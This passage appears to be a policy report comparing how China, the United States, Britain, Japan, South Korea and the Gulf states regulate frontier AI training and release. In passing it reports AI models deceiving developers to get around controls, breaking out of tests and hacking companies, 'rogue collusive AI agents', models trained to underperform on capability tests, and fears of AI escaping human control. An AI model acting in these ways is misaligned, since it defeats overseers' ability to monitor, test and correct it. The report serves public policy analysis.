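Chinese officials have also talked about more extreme dangers. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework which mentions that AI could one day copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

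These statements make it harder to claim that China's government has never considered the risk, but none of them is a law against building such a system. The framework is voluntary, and the agreement with Biden covers only one use of AI. A government can sincerely want to keep AI under human control and still believe that its own laboratories should build the most advanced models.

### Does Chinese law restrain research anyway?

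Political control could hold back research even though the 2023 measures exclude unreleased models. Most companies hope to release the models they train, so they can't easily ignore rules on training data until launch. Hunton notes that providers of companion services must use training data that aligns with core values, and the 2023 measures have their own rules on data. A developer may therefore leave out useful text from the beginning, and its researchers may avoid subjects that could cause trouble later. Officials also have wide discretion, which gives companies a reason to be more careful than the written rules require.

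In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model designed to reason through problems step by step. It performed well on mathematics and programming, but it refused many political questions or answered them with the official line. The following month Perplexity, an American AI company, published a version that it had trained further to answer those questions, and said that the model still reasoned as well as before. If so, political control had affected what R1 would say much more than its ability to solve problems.

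One model isn't enough to answer the question, and nobody knows what Chinese researchers would have tried under freer conditions. The rules probably hinder political scientists who study public opinion more than they hinder engineers, but they haven't prevented Chinese companies from building strong models. American export controls are the main reason these companies have limited access to advanced chips, which leads some of them to rent computing power abroad.

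### Different reasons for similar rules

The EU and China both regulate release more than research, but for different reasons. European legislators started from product safety and fundamental rights. A product can hurt its users and a surveillance system can violate the rights of the people it watches, but a model in a laboratory is not yet used by the public or on them. Chinese officials worry about what millions of people might read or believe. A model that only engineers can use does not threaten social stability in that way, and it may help the country catch up with the United States.

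If a university laboratory built an unusually flattering companion chatbot to study whether volunteers become attached to it, China would regulate the experiment more strictly than the EU. The EU's AI Act would probably not apply while the experiment stayed in the laboratory, though privacy law and the university's ethics rules would. China's rules on companion chatbots would probably not apply either, because the laboratory would not be offering a service to the public. But the team would need approval from an ethics committee, and perhaps from outside experts, because the chatbot could strongly affect the volunteers' emotions.

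Both approaches are weak against dangers from models that developers never release. An AI system that escaped from a laboratory or was stolen could cause harm without ever having been a product. The EU's rules on security and systemic risk partly address this, but mainly for models that are on the market or on their way there. China's government could act informally, since it has great power over domestic companies, but its published rules on generative AI largely do not cover unreleased models.

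China could also change course more easily than the EU. Its science ministry can revise the list of research that needs expert review, so it could, without a new law, add a category such as AI systems that design other AI systems. The EU would probably have to amend the Act, which requires agreement between the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Opponents could then argue in court that the EU was using its power over the single market to restrict science.

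## The United States: from reporting duties to proposals for licensing

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI comparable to the EU's AI Act, so presidents have set federal policy by executive order. An order can draw on powers that Congress granted for other purposes, but the next president can quickly revoke it. Since 2023, federal policy has moved from requiring reports on large training runs, to requiring none, to informally controlling some releases. Meanwhile, several states have passed their own laws, and some members of Congress now want developers to get approval before releasing a model.

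### The reporting duty of 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations, including planned runs. They had to describe how they protected the model's weights from theft and share the results of their safety tests. For models that learn mainly from biological sequences such as DNA, Biden set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, because a fairly small model of this kind might help someone design a pathogen.

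Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a reportable training run would take:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 12 days

Chips sit idle much of the time while data is moved to them, so a real cluster might run at 40% of its theoretical speed and take about 29 days. Officials would therefore have known about the clusters that could finish such a run in about a month. The duty affected very few models at first. The 405-billion-parameter model described earlier would have needed about 2.6 times as much training compute to reach the threshold.

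Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. He did not require prior approval, although some in the industry wanted that. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Companies no longer had to tell federal officials what they were training, but officials could still test models that companies chose to share. The government kept its testing centre, CAISI, which American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* traces to the AI Safety Institute that the Biden administration set up in 2023.

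### Does the government already approve models?

Trump's administration became more interested in testing after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the order told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

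Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public lost access to them. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States, and a company with millions of users can't easily check their nationality. A strict reading of the law could have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on their own company's models. In August a group of senators asked the administration whether it intended to use export controls against foreign nationals in the United States (Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)).

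OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government had asked for this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner treats these events, together with the unpublished framework of August, as equivalent to a licensing regime and says they starkly contradict the June order.

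The contradiction is clearer in politics than in law. The order says only that its own section creates no power to license models, and the Commerce Department's power over exports comes from a separate statute. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) describes how members of both parties pressed the department about its legal authority and its criteria for restoring access, possibly because of this legal distinction.

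Hashim and colleagues write that an approval requirement would in effect formalise current practice. This describes these two cases fairly, but no published rule requires approval, and two cases can't show that every developer waits for permission. OpenAI agreed to a request, and nobody knows what the government would have done if it had refused, although Anthropic's experience gave OpenAI a good reason to agree. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations.

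For a developer, this is in some ways worse than a licence, because a licensing law would normally set out criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Conner worries that an administration with secret rules could favour companies it likes, and Trump's government had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. But neither company had to stop training, so even if this amounted to licensing, it applied to releases and not research.

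### The White House accord

The agreement that Trump signed with six companies on 29 September returned to voluntary measures. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies promised internal controls over what their models can do, teams to run those controls, cooperation with outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

The deadlines came later, after a meeting on 3 December, when the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December. CNA reported that the companies had also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review their compliance, which is a rather weak promise. An auditor who finds a serious problem can report it, but the accord gives nobody the power to stop a model. Each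 company also chooses and pays its own auditor.

Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. In October, the force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This instruction was less specific than Biden's order, which specified the training runs companies had to report.

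### What the states require

California came close to a much stricter law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, developers would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

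Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could be just as dangerous. That is a reasonable criticism of compute thresholds. Exactly a year later he signed a successor, SB 53, whose main change was to drop the prohibition. SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, so the threshold can't have been his only concern about the first bill.

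California's SB 53 requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. These summaries give the state some information about models that are never released, which EU law may not require companies to provide. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which is small for companies of this size.

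New York's RAISE Act lost its prohibition in a similar way. The legislature's version, passed in June 2025, would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, although New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois has added the outside audits that start in 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Connecticut has a narrower law, which Tam describes as focused on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

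None of these states requires developers to get permission to train or release a model. An Illinois auditor could find that a company had broken its own safety framework, but a company with a weak framework might pass its audit every year.

### Attempts to override state law

Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws, which is called preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. But an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself.

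In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed a compromise draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have introduced federal rules for frontier developers and preempted state rules for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

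Companies want one set of rules for the whole country. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a warning from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, that conflicting state laws are especially expensive for small businesses and that some services might leave states where compliance is too hard. This is a good argument about age verification rules, one of his examples, but it is much weaker for frontier safety laws, because their main duties fall on companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and the states have copied a lot from one another. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year federal override of state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

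By the autumn, opponents of preemption were winning. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the main frontier AI bills in December would override stronger state laws. The federal rules would be a minimum, so if Congress passed a weak law, a developer in California would still have to follow California's stronger rules.

### The votes on data centres

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, many communities also voted on data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that over 40 measures to restrict them passed, though the total probably depends on what counts as a restriction. The law firm also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

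These were not votes on AI research. People who live near a data centre often worry about electricity prices, water, noise and land, and they might object just as much to one that stored bank records. A town that refuses a data centre doesn't forbid its residents to train a model on computers somewhere else, and the developer can usually look for another site. The exit poll can't separate views on AI from views on data centres, since it combined them in one question.

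Congress has so far treated data centres mainly as a problem of energy policy. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for people's electricity bills. If enough places refused new data centres, AI companies would eventually have less computing power for training, but this would also limit hospitals, film studios and everyone else who rents computers.

Voters seem to want AI to slow down. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI had developed too fast, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. The poll is better evidence of public opinion than the ballot measures, but it doesn't show which research people would give up.

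### The bills before Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced an early proposal in September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The Energy Department would test advanced models for dangers such as deceiving their operators or escaping control. The bill applies to models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have to take part in the testing and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

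The bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that cooperated fully could release one that had failed every test. This makes the bill closer to compulsory inspection than to licensing. But within 360 days the department would have to recommend permanent rules, which could include licensing. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed this as a sign that the sponsors took superintelligence seriously. The Senate sent the bill to a committee, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action since.

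Obernolte and Trahan turned their June draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July 2026. Trahan had joined Obernolte partly because of what Mythos could do to computer security, as LawAI recounts. Their bill relies on private auditors, whom a new official in the Commerce Department would license. The July version contained these main duties and powers:

- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in the June draft, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes.
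- These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a planned test and shows a much greater risk of catastrophe.
- The Commerce Secretary may issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the main rules (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). In November Trahan began a revision without Obernolte's formal support. According to Politico's reporting, which Lau and colleagues summarise, the revision would protect stricter state laws and require companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models and submit that work to audits.

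The FRONTIER Act lets the government stop research in an emergency but doesn't require developers to ask permission first. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require them to get permission before releasing a model. Independent organisations would test the models. In a September post, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he argued that developers were already losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents".

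The day before, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published the text of the SAFE AI Act, according to Targeted News Service. Maloy is a Republican from Utah, and Hashim and colleagues count this as the only one of the three December proposals with support from both parties. The act would require models to meet federal safety standards, and government employees would do the testing. A developer would be liable if its model did something unintended that harmed others.

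Opinions differ on whether the government should do the testing. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, argues that private testers lack the security clearances for some of the work. His American AI Security Act would assign the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Under this kind of licence, a staff shortage could delay a release by two months but not indefinitely. However, an overworked agency could let dangerous models through.

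The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. After certain serious incidents, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The bill might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test with an unreleased model. OpenAI had disclosed that breach two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

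Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the Commerce Department block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far had caused harm on that scale. Officials could seek to block a model before such harm occurred, but they would need convincing evidence that it was coming, which is hard to get for a new kind of model.

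| Proposal | Who could block a model | At what stage | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department, through fines | Release | Developer has not taken part in testing |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Secretary | Development, internal use or release | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | After release | Serious incident |
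| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department rules, after NSA review | Release | Developer has not followed NSA recommendations |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Release | No approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary; CAISI for the pace of development | Development or release | Failure to meet standards, or serious and immediate danger |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use | Near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage |

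Some members of Congress would go further. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, wants to require AI companies to have a public charter to operate, much as banks do. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and charters would need renewal every ten years. She has not turned this framework into a bill, though Sanders and Casar have introduced their bill to ban superintelligence outright.

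### A speed limit on AI development

The SAFE draft comes closest to regulating research. As Hashim and colleagues read it, CAISI could stop fully automated AI research and make a company limit either how fast its models' capabilities grow or the resources it puts into developing them.

Limits on inputs are easier to check, but they don't control capabilities directly. Suppose CAISI let a company double its training compute every year, and better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3, the slowest rate among the estimates that Barnett cites. The company's effective training compute, measured by what the old methods would have needed, would grow each year by a factor of:

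2 × 3 = 6

To hold that growth to a factor of 2, CAISI would have to make the company cut its actual training compute by a third every year, since 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67. The more AI systems speed up the search for better methods, the larger these cuts would have to be.

A limit on capabilities avoids this problem but needs a measure that everyone accepts. Developers could train a model to do badly on the test, or discover after an expensive training run that they had gone over the limit. CAISI would then have to decide what to do with a model that already existed. It could forbid the developer from using the model for further research, which is probably more practical than asking the developer to delete it.

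A more immediate problem is that most of the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, most of its provisions would start in September 2028. Rob Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. If that's right, the speed limit might take effect after the period it was meant for. A shorter delay would help only if CAISI could hire enough people to write and enforce the rules in time.

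### Competition and control

Trump sees AI as essential to global competition and to the American stock market, and he has resisted rules that might hold the industry back. Many supporters of regulation also want the United States to lead in AI. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, which includes the statement that "America must lead the world in artificial intelligence". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to slow down but opposes a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Casar replied that the country must ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

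The argument from competition is stronger against some rules than others. Reporting an incident takes a large company very little time. A 60-day review before release delays its income from a model, but its researchers can use the model and train the next one while they wait. A speed limit on development would give rivals a chance to catch up, so the fear of China deserves more weight there. Some safety rules could help the United States compete. Wiblin thinks the Chinese government may well be stealing model weights from American companies, and he wants Congress to make the companies improve their security before they train anything more powerful.

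On the other side, Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself, and that AI companies are writing their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) gives this as the reason for civil penalties and emergency powers. The incidents support her case for outside oversight, since companies designed the tests and failed to contain the models. They are weaker evidence for the more extreme fear that AI could permanently escape human control. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who holds that fear, compares trying to build superintelligence to Russian roulette.

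Both sides also have to consider what happens if they are wrong. If the danger turns out to be small, a licensing law will have delayed some useful products and made it harder for new companies to enter the market, but Congress can repeal it. If the danger is as great as Russell thinks, a country that waited for clear proof might be unable to correct its mistake. This favours some precaution, though it doesn't establish how much, and a rule that slowed only American companies might not reduce the danger.

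### The votes needed

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so its sponsors must introduce it again. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so a bill's supporters will need four Republicans even if every Democrat votes with them.

If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him:

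House: 290 − 259 = 31 Republicans

Senate: 67 − 56 = 11 Republicans

Three House seats were still undecided at the start of December, so Democrats might need as few as 28 Republicans there. Wiblin considers 60 Senate votes achievable for an AI bill but thinks an override would be hard unless sponsors weakened the bill until it was of little use. He thinks only another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack would change this. Trump might also sign a bill. His administration has already restricted two companies' models, and the accord he signed leaves room for later regulation. But a law with published criteria and judicial review would limit the discretion he has now.

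Presidents find it hard to veto the annual defence bill and government funding bills, so Congress could use them to pass modest measures, such as more money for CAISI. It can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Wiblin wants Congress to ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among other things, which models they are training now and how much computing power they are using. Until January 2025, Biden's order required companies to report their largest training runs to the government.

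## Countries that chose light rules: Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states

Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia all let companies train frontier models without a licence, but their laws differ. Britain has no statute on frontier AI, so developers there only have to follow general laws such as those on copyright and privacy. Japan passed a statute to promote AI, and it gives companies hardly any duties. South Korea's law is binding, but its safety rules apply only to very large models. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have no comparable safety laws and offer developers land, electricity and capital. By the end of 2026, however, Britain and Japan were both discussing stricter rules.

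### Britain: testing without legal powers

British governments have considered binding rules since at least February 2024, when the Conservatives said that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced systems, as Computer Weekly reported. Labour promised such rules in its manifesto that year but had not introduced a bill by early December 2026. In a ministerial answer from November 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Lloyd pointed out that data protection, competition and equality law already applied to AI. She added that the government would take further steps if it needed to.

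These laws mostly apply once someone uses an AI system. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* noted that British regulators can't test AI systems before release or block a release they consider too dangerous. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, has proposed a bill to ban superintelligence.

Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that tests advanced models and studies their risks. It employs over a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Associated Press (2026) puts its budget at eight times that of CAISI, the American testing centre, which gets about $10 million a year. But AISI isn't a regulator, and developers decide whether to let it test their models.

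Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 parliamentary report that found some developers had not given AISI access to their models before release, although they had agreed to do so at the Bletchley Park summit. Westminster Brief records that in May 2026 a minister told Parliament AISI had worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including with Anthropic on Mythos. Voluntary access seems to have improved a lot, but a company could still refuse it or give the testers too little time to find anything.

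The UK government's case for waiting is that rules go out of date. In evidence published by Parliament, a government witness argued that "static forms of regulation" may not suit a technology that changes so quickly, and that the state should first build its own expertise. The witness was right about detailed technical rules, such as compute thresholds. But the argument is weaker against giving a regulator general powers to inspect a model or halt a release, since officials could adapt their use of those powers as models changed.

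### Has Britain already banned superintelligence?

At the Labour Party's conference in autumn 2026, Narayan claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said that the country lacks the electricity and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

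Britain's shortage of electricity is a practical limit, not a legal one, and the country could build more power stations. British copyright law lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission if the research is non-commercial, but a company that wants to train a product on protected text normally needs a licence from the owners. A frontier model needs so much text that buying all the licences would be slow and expensive.

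John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that copies protected works without permission risks a lawsuit from their owners but has probably not committed a crime. Copyright also does not depend on how capable a model is. A developer with enough licensed data could lawfully train a superintelligent model, while copying a few novels without permission might break the law even if the model trained on them was very weak.

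Copyright law also depends on where the copying happens. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was an infringing copy, though Getty later got permission to appeal. British copyright law probably discourages commercial training in Britain, but if the ruling stands, a company can train its model in another country and offer it in Britain without a licence for the training data.

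### The committee's ten gaps

On 18 November 2026 a House of Commons committee published the most detailed criticism so far of Britain's approach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps. Britain has no definition of unacceptable risk, no legal power to get access to a model and no independent check on what developers claim about safety. Developers don't have to report incidents or provide safety evidence before a release, and no authority can order them to stop. The committee also wanted better controls on training and internal use, stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, clearer liability, more ways for people to seek redress and more protection for whistleblowers. (It counts liability and redress as one gap.)

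Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. According to the Society for Computers and Law, the committee heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Former employees described commercial pressure and contracts that discouraged staff from raising concerns.

The committee wants the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and appoint a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service already in use. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Keeping AISI separate makes sense because companies might share less with testers who could also punish them.

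A power to pause training would go further than the EU's duty to report large training runs. It would not be a ban, because the regulator would have to identify a particular danger and could let the work resume. Its effect would depend largely on how "high-risk" is defined. A compute threshold would go out of date, and a test for dangerous abilities might detect them only after training had produced them.

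Britain could use this power only on work within its reach. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could keep a dangerous American model off the British market but could not stop its training. It would have even less control over Chinese models with published weights, because anyone in Britain could already have downloaded them.

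The committee also makes an economic argument for regulation. Using OECD estimates, it calculates that AI could raise productivity enough to make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but it argues that businesses won't adopt AI they don't trust. Some businesses are probably waiting for clearer rules, but the £400 billion estimate doesn't measure how much of the gain depends on regulation.

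### The Manchester Compact

Twelve days later, on 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter from AISI, which thought that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". AISI also thought that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, although it was "highly uncertain" about this, according to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems.

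Burnham proposed four safeguards, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can intervene;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

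Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree to these principles in a "Manchester Compact". The leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait until then to act.

None of the four safeguards forbids or limits training. The first could do so if governments took it literally, because a developer that couldn't show that people would stay in control of its next model would have to stop. But Burnham did not say who would judge this or what would happen to a developer that failed. G20 agreements aren't usually legally binding, and the members decide by consensus. The United States is a member, and President Trump has dismissed the idea that AI needs guardrails. The most likely result is an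 agreement on testing and transparency that each government carries out as it sees fit.

In Britain, Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and his government has put another £500 million towards testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services. The nearest thing to new AI legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. As the government describes it, the bill would not require data centres to report large training runs. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out plans to consider whether the reporting system should also cover serious AI incidents and near misses.

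The Commons committee warned that work on an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. The warning seems fair, since Britain could require incident reports without waiting for the G20. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not announce a frontier AI bill.

### Japan: a law to promote AI

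Japan passed its AI law in May 2025 and brought it fully into force that September. The first article of Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) states the law's purpose and describes AI as fundamental to the country's economy and society. Most of the law concerns the duties of public bodies. It creates a national AI headquarters led by the cabinet and requires the government to write a plan for AI research and use.

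Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* explains that the law requires private companies only to cooperate with the authorities. The government can investigate and advise companies, but the law has no penalties. Some companies apparently did not cooperate with investigations.

Japanese copyright law probably matters more to developers. Since January 2019, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act has let people use protected works without permission when the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings they express. The article gives data analysis as an example and covers companies as well as universities. A Japanese company can usually copy a million novels to train a language model, because the purpose is to extract statistical patterns, not to enjoy the novels.

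The exception doesn't apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, for instance when a developer copies a database that the owner sells for data analysis. Under official guidance from 2024, a developer can also lose the exception by training a model specifically to reproduce parts of the works it learned from. Even if the exception covers the training, the developer can be liable if its model later produces something too close to a protected work. Despite these limits, training that is lawful in Japan could infringe copyright in Britain.

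Japan also changed its privacy law in July 2026, partly to make it easier to use data for AI development, but the changes introduced financial penalties for some serious violations, according to Mondaq's *Amendments To The Act On The Protection Of Personal Information Promulgated*. In October the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, ordered an action plan to spread the use of AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Compile Action Plan for Spreading AI Use*.

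Japan's government is preparing to make its AI law stricter. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026) summarises the outline of an amendment that an official panel presented on 27 November 2026. Providers of very capable AI services would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and report serious harm to the government. The rules would also cover foreign companies with enough users in Japan. If a company broke the rules, the government would first recommend a correction, and would issue an order only if the company ignored the recommendation without good reason. Only a company that defied the order or refused to provide information would face a penalty.

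The panel's text gives no figure for fines, but the newspaper Nikkei reported that they could reach 100 million yen, or about $627,000. That would be less than California's maximum of $1 million. A public order might worry large companies more than the fine, especially if they sell to the Japanese government.

The amendment would leave research largely alone. The panel ruled out penalising companies directly for their AI research, and the new duties would apply only to services with users in Japan. A model that stayed inside a laboratory would probably not be covered, however capable it was. The panel suggested training compute as one way to identify very capable services, but left the technical details to government guidelines, which officials could update without going back to parliament. Ministers plan to submit the bill in 2027.

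### South Korea: binding rules for very large models

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires the state to promote research, training data and data centres. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, label some of its output, and take extra care with systems used in areas such as health care and hiring. These duties on companies make South Korea less permissive than Japan on paper.

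The Act's safety rules apply to systems that are trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that also meet criteria set by the science ministry. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and monitor and respond to safety incidents. The rules don't require them to get permission to train the system.

Fines under the Act can reach 30 million won, or about $20,000, which large developers could easily afford. The ministry said it would wait at least a year before imposing any. The grace period gives smaller companies time to learn the rules, but it also leaves it unclear for now how strictly officials will enforce them.

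The South Korean government is also helping companies build larger models. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 processors to the government and to companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. The government wants domestic models that don't depend on American or Chinese developers, so it has a reason to avoid setting the threshold low enough to slow Korean companies.

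### The Gulf states: power, capital and American chips

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia attract AI developers mainly with cheap energy, state investment funds, and governments that can approve large building projects quickly. Neither has a law on frontier AI comparable to the EU's or South Korea's, though both have published ethical principles.

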